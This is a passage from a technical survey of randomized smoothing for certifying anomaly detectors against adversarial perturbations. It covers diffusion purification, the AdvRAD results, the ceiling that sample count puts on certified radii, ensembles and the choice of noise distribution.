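If noise especially harms reconstruction, smoothing should hurt reconstruction-based detectors more than others. Liu and colleagues smoothed three detectors on eight datasets at σ = 0.5, though not to test this prediction. TimesNet scores reconstruction error, while COUTA and DeepSVDDTS are one-class detectors. The table shows the number of datasets on which smoothing raised or lowered the AUC without an attack, and the average share of windows with a certified radius above zero.

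| Detector | AUC rose | AUC fell | Average share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet (reconstruction) | 2 | 5 | 51% |
| COUTA (one-class) | 4 | 4 | 63% |
| DeepSVDDTS (one-class) | 6 | 2 | 76% |

The order is what the linear example would suggest, and Liu and colleagues attribute DeepSVDDTS's good results to its handling of noisy data. But the evidence is weak. Only one detector is reconstruction-based, and its AUC was already above 0.9 on every dataset, so it had less room to improve. The radii are also DTW radii, which can be zero when the ℓ2 radius isn't.

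Smoothing doesn't necessarily harm detection, since the AUC rose in 12 of the 24 combinations. One likely reason is that the median score over many noisy copies is steadier than a single output. The denoiser placed before the detector may also help.

### A denoiser inside the smoothed detector

A denoiser placed before the detector doesn't invalidate the certificate, as long as the smoothing noise is added first. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach to certify pretrained classifiers without retraining them. Diffusion models are natural denoisers, but according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), denoising in many steps is slow and accumulates errors, which is a reason to use a single step.

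The denoiser can be random, provided its randomness is independent of the smoothing noise. If the operator denoises the window before adding the smoothing noise rather than after, the certified radius applies to the denoised window. A small change to the raw window might move the denoised one by more than that radius.

A valid proof is not much use if the denoiser has erased the anomaly. In the linear example, suppose the denoiser multiplies everything in the discarded directions by a factor s. If s is not 0, every score is multiplied by s², and once the operator resets the threshold, every decision and radius is the same as before. If s is 0, the denoiser returns only the part of the input that fits normal data, so every score is 0 and the detector can't find anything.

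A denoiser increases the radius only if it shrinks the noise more than the anomaly, so its designer needs to know something about the anomalies. If all faults were slow drifts that lie in 5 of the 45 discarded directions, a denoiser could remove the other 40. At the same margin m, the radius would rise from 0.78 to 6/√38.5 ≈ 0.97. But the same denoiser would remove most of a sudden spike.

### Purification removes the anomaly with the attack

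Cao and colleagues measured how much denoising images first worsens anomaly detection. They used DiffPure, a defence for classifiers that adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's small changes so that the model returns a clean image. They placed DiffPure before CFA, the detector that performed best on clean images in their tests, and trained the diffusion model on normal images. The number of diffusion steps, up to 1,000, determines how much noise DiffPure adds. The table gives averages over the 15 product categories of MVTec AD, with attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255.

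| Detector | Clean AUC | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CFA alone | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| DiffPure (5 steps) + CFA | 93.2 | 22.7 |
| DiffPure (25 steps) + CFA | 89.6 | 42.4 |
| DiffPure (50 steps) + CFA | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| DiffPure (100 steps) + CFA | 78.7 | 53.2 |
| DiffPure (200 steps) + CFA | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| DiffPure (300 steps) + CFA | 63.0 | 49.6 |
| AdvRAD | 93.9 | 81.1 |

Most of the attack survives a few diffusion steps, but with many steps the AUC is poor even without an attack. Under attack, the AUC never rises much above 50, the value expected from random scores. Cao and colleagues conclude that the purifier removes the anomaly together with the attack, and they show a leather image from which DiffPure erased a colour defect. For screws, the clean AUC fell from 95.5 to 64.2 after only 5 steps, probably because the defects are small.

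For toothbrushes, the AUC fell to 36.4 at 300 steps. If the purifier had only erased the anomalies, defective and intact toothbrushes would have become indistinguishable and the AUC would have fallen to about 50. The purifier must also have changed the intact toothbrushes in ways that raised their scores.

The damage also varies between products. On BTAD, a smaller collection with three industrial products, DiffPure with 100 steps had a clean AUC of 89.8 and an AUC of 74.6 under attack. For cables, pills and transistors in MVTec AD, the best purification setting did better under attack than AdvRAD.

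Zhang explains in more detail why the noise removes both defects and normal detail. A diffusion model that denoises in several steps makes a guess at the clean image in each step and moves part of the way towards it. If the image still carries a share cₖ of the anomaly at step k, and the guess contains a share gₖ, then after the step the image carries

cₖ₊₁ = ρₖcₖ + (1 − ρₖ)gₖ,

where ρₖ is the next noise level divided by the current one. Even if the guess contains no trace of the anomaly, a share ρₖcₖ survives the step. The same equation holds for any other feature of the image, such as the grain of a piece of wood.

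Detection therefore depends on how much of each feature the guess retains. For synthetic defects pasted into normal images, DeCo-Diff's guess retained 34% of the defect at the highest noise level and 95% at the lowest. It retained 84% and 99% of the normal detail at the same levels. More noise thus erases more of the defect, but also some of the normal detail. After DeCo-Diff's usual five steps, 58% of the synthetic defect remained.

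Zhang didn't test attacks, but the equation shows why purification is difficult. A purifier that runs before another detector has to keep the defect and remove the attack, but its training on normal images hasn't taught it about either. Classifiers avoid this problem because small details rarely change the class. Nguyen and Ta (2026) found in *NADD* that more noise made purification more effective for image classifiers, as long as a correction kept the result close to the original image.

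### AdvRAD uses the erasure as its score

Cao and colleagues designed AdvRAD to make use of the diffusion model's tendency to erase defects. Instead of passing the reconstruction to a separate detector, AdvRAD adds noise to the image, reconstructs it, and compares the result with the original input. If the model replaces a defect with normal material, the difference is large, so the score is high. The model can remove the attack along with the defect because the score depends on what was removed.

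The reconstruction takes one step. From an image x and Gaussian noise ε, AdvRAD forms √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the number of diffusion steps grows. The network produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and AdvRAD subtracts it and rescales the result. Writing out the algebra gives

reconstruction − x = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) · (ε − ε̂).

The reconstruction error is therefore proportional to the error in the estimated noise. If the network estimates the noise perfectly, the noise cancels and the score is zero. On a defect, the estimate is wrong because it includes some of the unusual pixels as noise. In the smoothed linear autoencoder, by contrast, the noise remains in the residual.

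AdvRAD compares the image with its reconstruction at four resolutions, averages the squared errors, and smooths them over neighbouring pixels. It then subtracts each pixel's average error on normal training images and uses the largest absolute deviation as the score. By default it uses 100 diffusion steps. With the usual noise schedule, the added noise then has a standard deviation of about 17% of the brightness range, roughly twenty times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel. One-step reconstruction took half a second per image on an older graphics card, compared with 46 seconds for the full sequence, and was at least as accurate on the three categories tested.

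Averaged across products, AdvRAD's AUC was 81.1 under attack and 93.9 on clean images. Under attack, it was 99.6 for metal grids but only 38.9 for cables and 39.0 for pills. The best amount of noise also depends on the product. Increasing the noise from 100 to 300 steps lowered the clean AUC for screws from 99.3 to 66 but raised it for transistors from 90.6 to 93.2.

These figures are empirical, and randomized defences are especially easy to overrate because an attacker computes a gradient with one draw of the noise but faces another at test time. In work on classifiers, *FlowPure* (2025) notes that researchers have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robustness fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness.

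Cao and colleagues also tried stronger attacks. On ViSA, another set of product images, an attack that averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws lowered AdvRAD's AUC from 81.3 to 73.9. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on four MVTec AD categories. The average AUC was 96.9 under the ordinary attack and 75.6 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defences. AdvRAD is still far more robust than the undefended detectors, whose AUC was close to 0 under the ordinary attack, but its worst-case AUC could be well below 81.1.

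AdvRAD's internal noise does not amount to randomized smoothing either. The smoothing proof requires the score to depend on the input only through noisy copies, but AdvRAD compares its reconstruction with the input itself, which the attacker controls directly. To get certificates, Cao and colleagues add separate Gaussian noise to the image before the whole procedure. AdvRAD then compares the reconstruction with a noisy image, so the residual contains the smoothing noise, as it did for the linear autoencoder. They call this a major limitation because strong smoothing noise can hide the anomalous features.

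### Other diffusion-based detectors under attack

Using a diffusion model doesn't by itself make a detector robust. AnoDDPM, an earlier detector for medical images, uses simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image, instead of Gaussian noise. When Cao and colleagues tested it with AdvRAD's one-step reconstruction and scoring, it scored 84.0 on clean images and 23.1 under attack.

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked GLAD, a detector that reconstructs images with a diffusion model and chooses the amount of noise for each image. Its AUC on MVTec AD fell from 99.3 to 11.8. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, four times as much as in the AdvRAD experiments, so the result doesn't show that GLAD is less robust than AdvRAD.

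Results are similar for a related task, detecting AI-generated images. Some detectors judge an image by how well a diffusion model can reconstruct it, and *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that attacks reduced the accuracy of such detectors to near chance. Neither adversarial training nor diffusion purification prevented this.

### Training on noisy normal data

Training with noise made smoothing work well for classifiers, but with enough data it makes no difference to a linear autoencoder. Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction, so the directions in which normal data vary most stay the same, and the autoencoder learns to keep the same ones. A neural network could in principle learn to reproduce the noise as well, but a network that can reproduce arbitrary noise can probably reproduce anomalies too, and then their scores would be low.

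The engineer can instead train the network as a denoiser, which reconstructs the clean window from a noisy copy. Detection then depends on how the denoiser handles anomalies. If the score compares the denoiser's output with the noisy copy, the score still includes the noise.

Cao and colleagues trained FastFlow and CFA, two detectors that compare image features, on normal images with added Gaussian noise. On four categories, the average AUC under attack was 0.45 for FastFlow and 2.7 for CFA, so the training gave almost no protection. But they ran both detectors without averaging over noisy copies of each image, so the results don't show whether the training would help a smoothed detector.

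Training on noise doesn't always help, even for classifiers. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, study two-class problems and prove that when the separate regions belonging to one class are far enough apart, training on noise can only reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs. When the regions are close together, it can improve accuracy, and their experiments suggest that this is the case for real image data. They also found that training with a different noise level from the one used for smoothing can give better results. This might be useful for detectors, where heavy training noise could teach the model to treat small faults as normal variation, but their theory assumes labels for both classes.

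Adversarial training on normal data alone also leaves anomalies unprotected. Nafez and colleagues' detector, PatchGuard, therefore adds artificial anomalies to the training data. It finds the main object in a normal image, distorts a rectangular patch of it, and trains on attacked versions of both the original and the distorted image. On MVTec AD, it reached an AUC of 71.1 under the attack that reduced GLAD to 11.8. Without an attack, its AUC was 88.1, about 11 points below GLAD's.

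Artificial anomalies could also give a smoothed detector the labelled noisy examples it lacks. An engineer could add Gaussian noise to both normal and distorted images and train the detector to tell the two apart. The detector would learn which departures from normal data to ignore, but only for faults that resemble the artificial ones. PatchGuard has no certificate, since Nafez and colleagues tested it only against attacks.

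## How do the noise level and the number of samples change the guarantee?

The certified radius is proportional to the noise level σ, so doubling the noise would double the radius if the noisy copies of a window still agreed as often. They usually agree less often, because strong noise hides anomalies. Very weak noise also gives small radii, because the operator can score only a limited number of copies, and that number limits the radius to a certain multiple of σ.

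### The sampling ceiling

Suppose the operator scores N noisy copies of a window and all of them are above the threshold. The true probability of scoring above it may still be less than 1. If it were b, all N copies would score above the threshold with probability bᴺ. Let α be the error rate, the accepted risk of a wrong certificate. The lower confidence bound is the value of b at which bᴺ equals α, which is α^(1/N). So no window can have a radius larger than

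σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

For α = 0.001, this gives the following ceilings.

| Noisy copies N | Lower bound if all agree | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Going from 1,000 copies to a million takes a thousand times as much computation but raises the ceiling by only 77%. Accepting more risk doesn't help much either, since the ceiling is 2.75σ with 1,000 copies and α = 0.05. The same ceiling applies to the median of the scores. Using a different percentile p raises it for one kind of attack and lowers it by the same amount for the other.

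Published results show the ceiling. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified image classifiers with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, which puts the ceiling at a radius of 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 35.3% at a radius of 0.75 and exactly 0 at 1.0. At σ = 0.5, it was 11.2% at 1.5 and exactly 0 at 1.75.

### Why a middle noise level is best

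The linear autoencoder from the previous section shows both effects. For its anomaly with a residual of length 3, the radius was 6/√(90σ² + 36), assuming the operator knows the exact probability of scoring above the threshold. The last two columns show the radius the operator would typically get by sampling.

| Noise level σ | Radius, probability known | Ceiling, 1,000 copies | Typical radius, 1,000 copies | Typical radius, 100,000 copies |
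|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4.93 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

At σ = 0.1, the noisy scores lie about ten standard deviations above the threshold, so every copy scores above it and the ceiling cuts the radius from 0.99 to 0.25. At σ = 2, the noise adds 180 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of about 40, while the anomaly adds 9. Only 56% of the copies score above the threshold, so the ceiling doesn't matter, and 1,000 copies are barely enough to distinguish 56% from an even split. More copies help in both cases, but at σ = 2 they can't raise the radius above 0.30.

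With 1,000 copies, the best noise level in this example is around 0.35 to 0.4, which gives a typical radius of about 0.73. All of these figures use the normal approximation. At σ = 2, the exact distribution gives 0.17 instead of the approximation's 0.30, and 1,000 copies would usually be too few to certify anything.

### AdvRAD at three noise levels

Cao and colleagues certified AdvRAD on four categories of MVTec AD. Certified AUC counts an image in the detector's favour only if its decision is certified at the stated radius, so it is 0 when no image has a certificate that large. (As explained earlier, these figures are proved for the vote or the median, not for the mean that AdvRAD uses.)

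| Category | Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.0625 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| Grid | 0.0625 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Toothbrush | 0.0625 | 100 | 98.2 | 0 | 0 |
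| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 100 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 100 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 91.7 |
| Wood | 0.0625 | 98.5 | 87.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.125 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 84.8 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 79.2 | 66.7 |

At a radius of 0.05, the middle noise level is best or tied for best in every category. The highest level, σ = 0.25, works well for some categories but not others. Grid still has a certified AUC of 98.2 at radius 0.2, but Bottle has only 66.5 at radius 0, before any attack.

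When Cao and colleagues tripled AdvRAD's internal diffusion steps to 300, which adds far more noise than σ = 0.25, the clean AUC for bottles was still 97.9, so bottles are not simply hard to recognize in noise. Smoothing noise probably does more damage because, unlike the internal noise, it stays in the residual.

The zeros have a different cause, which looks like a limit that the number of samples sets on the certifiable radius. They appear at a radius of 0.1 for σ = 0.0625 and 0.2 for σ = 0.125, both 1.6σ, while every entry at 0.8σ is above zero. Grid's AUC drops from 99.9 to 0 between those two multiples of σ. If the detector were failing to detect the defects, the AUC would fall gradually and at different radii for different products.

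Cao and colleagues don't state the number of copies or the error rate. If α was 0.001, a ceiling below 1.6σ implies at most about 120 copies, and the entries above zero at 0.8σ imply at least 30, so a round number such as 100 would fit.

If so, the zeros don't measure AdvRAD's robustness, and a larger sample could replace many of them with positive values. With 1,000 copies, σ = 0.125 could certify radii up to 0.31. A larger sample matters most for Bottle, where the only nonzero entry at radius 0.2 is 12.4, which comes from a noise level that ruins detection. The obstacle is computing time, since 1,000 copies of one image take about eight minutes at half a second per reconstruction.

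### COUTA at four noise levels

Liu and colleagues varied σ for the one-class detector COUTA on five time-series datasets, keeping 1,000 copies and α = 0.001. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score followed by the mean certified radius. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). Liu and colleagues use the common point-adjusted version, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as caught if the detector flags any point in it. The radii are DTW radii, which can't exceed the ℓ2 radii they come from.

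| Dataset | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 0.956 / 0.007 | 0.961 / 0.037 | 0.961 / 0.080 | 0.913 / 0.202 |
| SMD | 0.504 / 0.025 | 0.624 / 0.083 | 0.673 / 0.121 | 0.315 / 0.456 |
| MSL | 0.841 / 0.003 | 0.706 / 0.057 | 0.830 / 0.108 | 0.739 / 0.294 |
| WATER | 0.515 / 0.192 | 0.598 / 0.070 | 0.555 / 0.161 | 0.462 / 0.261 |
| UCR-1 | 0.871 / 0.023 | 0.949 / 0.177 | 0.919 / 0.309 | 0.821 / 0.541 |

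In four of the five datasets, F1 is highest at σ = 0.5 or 1.0 and lowest at 2.0. The mean radius mostly keeps rising as σ increases. On SMAP, it grows from 0.007 to 0.202 while F1 falls only from 0.956 to 0.913, which may be a good trade. On SMD, raising σ from 1.0 to 2.0 nearly quadruples the mean radius but cuts F1 by more than half.

The mean radius can rise while detection gets worse because it includes every test window, whether the decision is right or wrong. Most windows are normal (about 96% of the time steps in SMD). As long as their noisy scores stay well below the threshold, their radii grow with σ, whatever happens to the anomalies. To choose a σ that protects against evasion, an operator needs the radii of the anomalies that the detector catches. Liu and colleagues plot a certified F1 score, which counts a caught anomaly only if it is certified at the given radius. On SMAP with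 σ = 1.0, this score is about 0.5 at a DTW radius of 0.2, compared with 0.961 without an attack.

WATER is an exception. Its mean radius falls from 0.192 at σ = 0.1 to 0.070 at σ = 0.5 before rising again. Its AUC is only 0.775 at σ = 0.1, compared with 0.989 at σ = 0.5, so the weakest noise gives very stable decisions but poor detection.

Some of the reported radii are too large for the stated settings. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.1, no radius can exceed 0.246, but the largest values in the sweep are 0.320 on SMAP, 0.426 on MSL and 0.473 on WATER. A radius of 0.473 at this σ would require more than six million copies per window. For another detector, DeepSVDDTS, three maxima are between 2.2 and 2.4 at σ = 0.5, where the limit is 1.23. Several of these maxima are just under 4.75σ, the radius for a probability of 0.999999, so a numerical cap in the code is one possible explanation. The general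 trend with σ may still hold after a correction, but the exact radii are doubtful, and the WATER exception could be partly due to the same problem.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

The best noise level σ differs from input to input, so a single σ is a compromise. But the operator can't simply pick the best σ for each window, because the smoothing proof compares noisy copies of the original input with noisy copies of the altered one and is valid only if both sets have the same spread. If the attacker's change also led the operator to choose a different σ, the proof would fail.

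Sun and colleagues prove that the noise level σ only has to stay constant near the input. If no change smaller than R₁ alters the chosen noise level, and no change smaller than R₂ alters the decision at that level, the decision is certified up to the smaller of R₁ and R₂. To obtain R₁, they train a second classifier that picks σ from a short list, and smooth it with its own fixed noise level. Each certificate gets half of the permitted error rate, so the total risk stays at α. With 10,000 copies, halving α lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

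According to Sun and colleagues, some earlier methods stored a region with a constant noise level σ around each test input, so an answer could depend on earlier inputs. That would be awkward for a detector that processes a continuous stream.

Their certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, were as follows.

| Radius | σ = 0.5 for all | σ = 1.0 for all | σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 |
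| 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

At every radius, one of the fixed noise levels does better than choosing the level for each image. But with the per-image choice, a single system comes fairly close to the better fixed level at small radii and still certifies some images at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it took about 60% more computing time than standard smoothing. An operator who cares about only one radius may be better off tuning a single σ.

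Sun and colleagues tested only classifiers. To train the noise chooser, they first compute which σ gives the largest radius for each training example. This method is poorly suited to detectors, because a chooser trained only on normal data would learn which noise level suits normal windows and might choose badly for anomalies. But the theorem allows any rule for choosing σ, including one that needs no training.

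The linear autoencoder roughly shows the possible gain. A stronger anomaly, with a residual of length 6 instead of 3, tolerates more noise, and its best level is about σ = 0.9. Suppose the operator first computes the median score at σ = 0.6, then uses σ = 0.9 for windows with a high median and σ = 0.36 for the rest. Each level needs its own threshold, again 3 above the average score that noise alone produces. The proof allows separate thresholds because the threshold changes only when σ does. The table gives the radii for 1,000 copies in each stage, accounting for the ceiling but no other sampling error.

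| Noise level | Normal window | Anomaly, length 3 | Anomaly, length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 for all | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 for all | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| 0.36 or 0.9, chosen per window | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.48 |

The per-window rule matches the better fixed noise level in every column. At σ = 0.9, the strong anomaly would have a radius of about 2.2 if perturbations could not change the choice of σ, but the first stage can certify that choice only up to a radius of 1.48. More noise in the first stage would raise this limit but make weak and strong anomalies harder to tell apart. The method seems promising for detectors, although a real network may not separate the windows as neatly.

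### Averaging several models

Another way to get larger radii is to make the noisy copies agree more often at the same σ. Suppose the noisy scores follow a normal distribution whose mean is a distance μ above the threshold, with standard deviation s. The radius is then σμ/s, so a smaller spread gives a larger radius. Averaging the outputs of m models multiplies the variance by

(1 + ζ(m − 1))/m,

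where ζ is the correlation between the models' outputs under noise. With five models and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its old value and the radius grows by 29%. If ζ = 1, there is no gain.

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) train only one network, on noisy series with about 10% of the time steps randomly masked (set to zero). At test time, they apply five fixed masks to each noisy copy, average the five outputs, and count the result as one vote. Training took about a fifth as long as for an ensemble of five networks.

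They keep the masks fixed, saying the proof requires the same output for the same input. But masks can be random for the same reason a denoiser can, so fresh masks for every noisy copy should also be valid if the operator draws them independently of the noise.

Masks gave large gains on ChlorineConcentration, a set of sensor series that is especially easy to attack. With a convolutional network and σ = 0.4, the average certified radius was 0.243 for a single model, 0.361 for a deep ensemble, and 0.532 to 0.540 with masks, at similar accuracy. An attack of ℓ2 size 0.25 succeeded 55% of the time against the single model, 35% against the deep ensemble, and 24 to 26% with masks.

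Masks did much worse on SyntheticControl, a simulated dataset. With the same network type and noise level, they lowered the average radius from 0.902 to about 0.8 and the accuracy from 99.7% to between 84 and 91%. Dong and colleagues also advise against masks for recurrent networks, which read a series step by step and are sensitive to missing values. The deep ensemble was more dependable, though it also sometimes had a smaller average radius than the single model.

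Averaging can't raise the sampling ceiling. On CBF, an easy dataset, the average radius at σ = 0.1 was 0.248 for the single convolutional model, the deep ensemble and both types of mask. This is about 2.5σ, close to the 2.46σ limit for the 1,000 copies used in the test. (That limit was calculated with a slightly different confidence interval.) Five models also need five evaluations per noisy copy. In the same computing time, the operator could run one model on 5,000 copies and raise the ceiling to 2.99σ. The extra copies are a better use of that time when a window's copies already agree, and an ensemble is better when they often disagree.

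One clear advantage of ensembles for anomaly detection is that they need no labelled anomalies. The operator can train several detectors on the same normal data and average their scores before applying the threshold, and the proof still holds. Whether the radius grows depends on ζ. Linear autoencoders trained on the same data all keep the same directions, so they give identical scores for the same noisy copy and averaging has no effect. Neural networks differ more from one another, but much of the spread in a reconstruction error comes from noise in the input, which all members share.

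Masks are riskier. If the detector scores only the time steps that a mask keeps, averaging over masks weights almost every step equally, so the average is close to the ordinary score. If it also scores the zeroed steps, it may flag the gaps as anomalies unless it was trained on data with such gaps. Dong and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the correlation between the noisy scores of real anomaly detectors still needs to be measured.

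## Does the choice of noise distribution matter?

All the certificates so far used Gaussian noise of equal strength on every reading. Smoothing also works with other distributions, but the choice determines which input changes the certificate covers. Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 radius, whereas Laplace and uniform noise give ℓ1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Varying the noise strength across channels gives each channel its own limit.

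Gaussian noise looks like the best default of these three distributions for an anomaly detector. How the operator divides the noise among the channels probably matters more, because it determines which sensors the guarantee protects.

### Laplace and uniform noise

Uniform noise has the simplest proof. Suppose the operator adds to each reading an independent random number, drawn evenly from the range −λ to λ. The noisy copies of a window then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and an attack shifts the cube. Where the old and new cubes overlap, the noisy copies are equally dense before and after the attack, so the attacker can change votes only outside the overlap. If the attacker changes reading i by δᵢ, the overlap is a share

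∏(1 − |δᵢ|/2λ) ≥ 1 − Σ|δᵢ|/2λ

of the cube. The vote for the current decision can therefore fall by at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the change. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority decision (in this section, p is not a percentile). The decision stays the same as long as ‖δ‖₁ is below

2λ(p − 1/2).

Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, with a density proportional to e^(−|x|/λ). Its ℓ1 radius is

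−λ ln(2(1 − p)).

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives both formulas from one rule. If every reading gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution with a concave log-density, the ℓ1 radius is the value that a single noise draw stays below with probability p. The paper also shows that p alone can't justify a larger radius. For Gaussian noise, the rule gives σΦ⁻¹(p), the same number as the ℓ2 radius. The rule also covers detectors that threshold the median noisy score.

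The table compares ℓ1 radii for three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the last row, p is the lower bound an operator gets when all 100,000 noisy copies agree.

| p | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.99993 | 1.91 | 3.14 | 0.87 |

Uniform noise gives the largest certified radius when the vote among noisy samples is fairly close, and Laplace noise does when the vote is nearly unanimous. The uniform radius can never exceed λ, which is 0.87 here, so extra samples soon stop helping. Extra samples raise the maximum certifiable radius faster with Laplace noise than with Gaussian noise.

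In practice p also depends on the noise, because a model may tolerate one kind better than another. Yang and colleagues trained image classifiers at a range of noise levels and took the best certified accuracy at each radius. On ImageNet, uniform noise reached 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2, uniform noise reached 43% and Laplace noise 16%. Uniform noise also beat Gaussian noise in ℓ1. This fits their theory, in which noise with cube-shaped contours is best in ℓ1 for inputs whose vote is barely above one half. For ℓ2, spherical contours are best, and none of the other spherical distributions they tried did better than the Gaussian.

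An ℓ1 certificate is still weaker than a Gaussian certificate with the same radius, because the Gaussian one covers every change up to that ℓ2 size, including many with a much larger ℓ1 size. In the SMAP spacecraft data, for example, a window of 50 time steps and 25 channels has 1,250 readings. A change of 0.01 to every reading has an ℓ1 size of 12.5 but an ℓ2 size of only 0.35. At p = 0.9, the Gaussian certificate in the table covers this change, and the other two fall far short. An ℓ1 certificate is useful mainly against an attacker who can alter only a few readings.

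### Which noise suits a reconstruction error?

The linear autoencoder from earlier sections, with its 50 readings and 45 discarded directions, gives a rough idea of how noise affects a reconstruction-based detector. At a given σ, every kind of noise raises the average score by the same amount. But the spread of the scores depends on the tails of the noise distribution, because the score squares the noise.

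If the discarded directions involve all readings about equally, the squared noise adds slightly less than half as much variance to the score with uniform noise as with Gaussian noise, and more than twice as much with Laplace noise. In this case, with σ = 0.5 and the threshold again 3 above the average score of a normal window, the anomaly with a residual of length 3 has an ℓ1 radius of about 0.8 with Gaussian or uniform noise and 0.6 with Laplace noise. The normal window has an ℓ1 radius of about 0.6 with Gaussian noise, 0.8 with uniform noise and 0.3 with Laplace noise.

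Laplace noise is a poor choice for this detector. Uniform noise makes false alarms harder to trigger, but only if the attacker's budget is measured in the ℓ1 norm. Neural networks may respond differently, and the experiments above don't settle this because they used classifiers trained on labelled images. Liu and colleagues used Gaussian noise in all their experiments on anomaly detectors.

### Uniform noise doesn't give a large ℓ∞ radius

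In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend their certificate to other norms. They propose Laplace noise for ℓ1, which is correct, and uniform noise for ℓ∞. In both cases, they replace the Gaussian curve in the percentile lemma with the one-dimensional distribution of the noise. For the median score and uniform noise between −τ and τ, this would give an ℓ∞ radius of 2τ(p − 1/2).

The formula is correct for a single reading but already fails for two. An ℓ∞ budget of r lets the attacker change all d readings by r at once, which leaves an overlap between the old and new cubes of only

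(1 − r/2τ)^d.

For τ = 1, r = 0.02 and d = 1,250, as for a SMAP window, the overlap is 0.99^1250, or about 0.0000035. A base detector could raise an alarm everywhere inside the original cube and nowhere else. Before the attack, every noisy copy would trigger the alarm, so the formula would give a radius close to 1. After a change of 0.02 per reading, fewer than four copies in a million would trigger it, so the smoothed detector would not raise an alarm.

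The derivation assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every direction, once each direction is scaled to suit the norm, but uniform noise does not. The noise on one reading is spread evenly from −τ to τ, while the average noise over 1,250 readings is almost always close to zero. An attacker who shifts all the readings up, or all of them down, moves this average far outside its usual range.

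The overlap also gives the correct radius. The vote can fall by at most 1 − (1 − r/2τ)^d, so the decision is safe as long as r is below

2τ(1 − (3/2 − p)^(1/d)).

With 1,000 noisy copies that all agree, this limit is about 0.0011 for the SMAP window, whereas the one-dimensional formula gives 0.99. Gaussian noise of the same variance would cover changes of up to about 0.040 in every reading, although this limit also shrinks as windows grow. The larger limit for Gaussian noise agrees with experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which noise with spherical contours did better than noise with cubical contours against ℓ∞ changes.

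*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* describes finding an ℓ∞ certificate for uniform noise in many dimensions as an open problem. The formula above seems to solve it, since it follows directly from a result on uniform noise by Yang and colleagues, but the radius it gives is too small to be very useful.

The error doesn't affect the reported results of Liu and colleagues, which all use Gaussian noise and ℓ2 radii. It would affect anyone who followed the appendix to build an ℓ∞ certificate or the DTW certificate derived from it.

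### A different noise level for each channel

Sensors differ in how much noise a detector can tolerate on them and in how easily an attacker can reach them. The operator can therefore give each channel c its own noise level σ_c. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove that a decision with majority p then survives every change that satisfies

Σ(δ_c/σ_c)² ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)².

If a window has several time steps, the sum includes every reading of every channel. The changes that satisfy this condition form an ellipsoid that is longest along the channels with the most noise. A corresponding result for uniform noise uses absolute values instead of squares.

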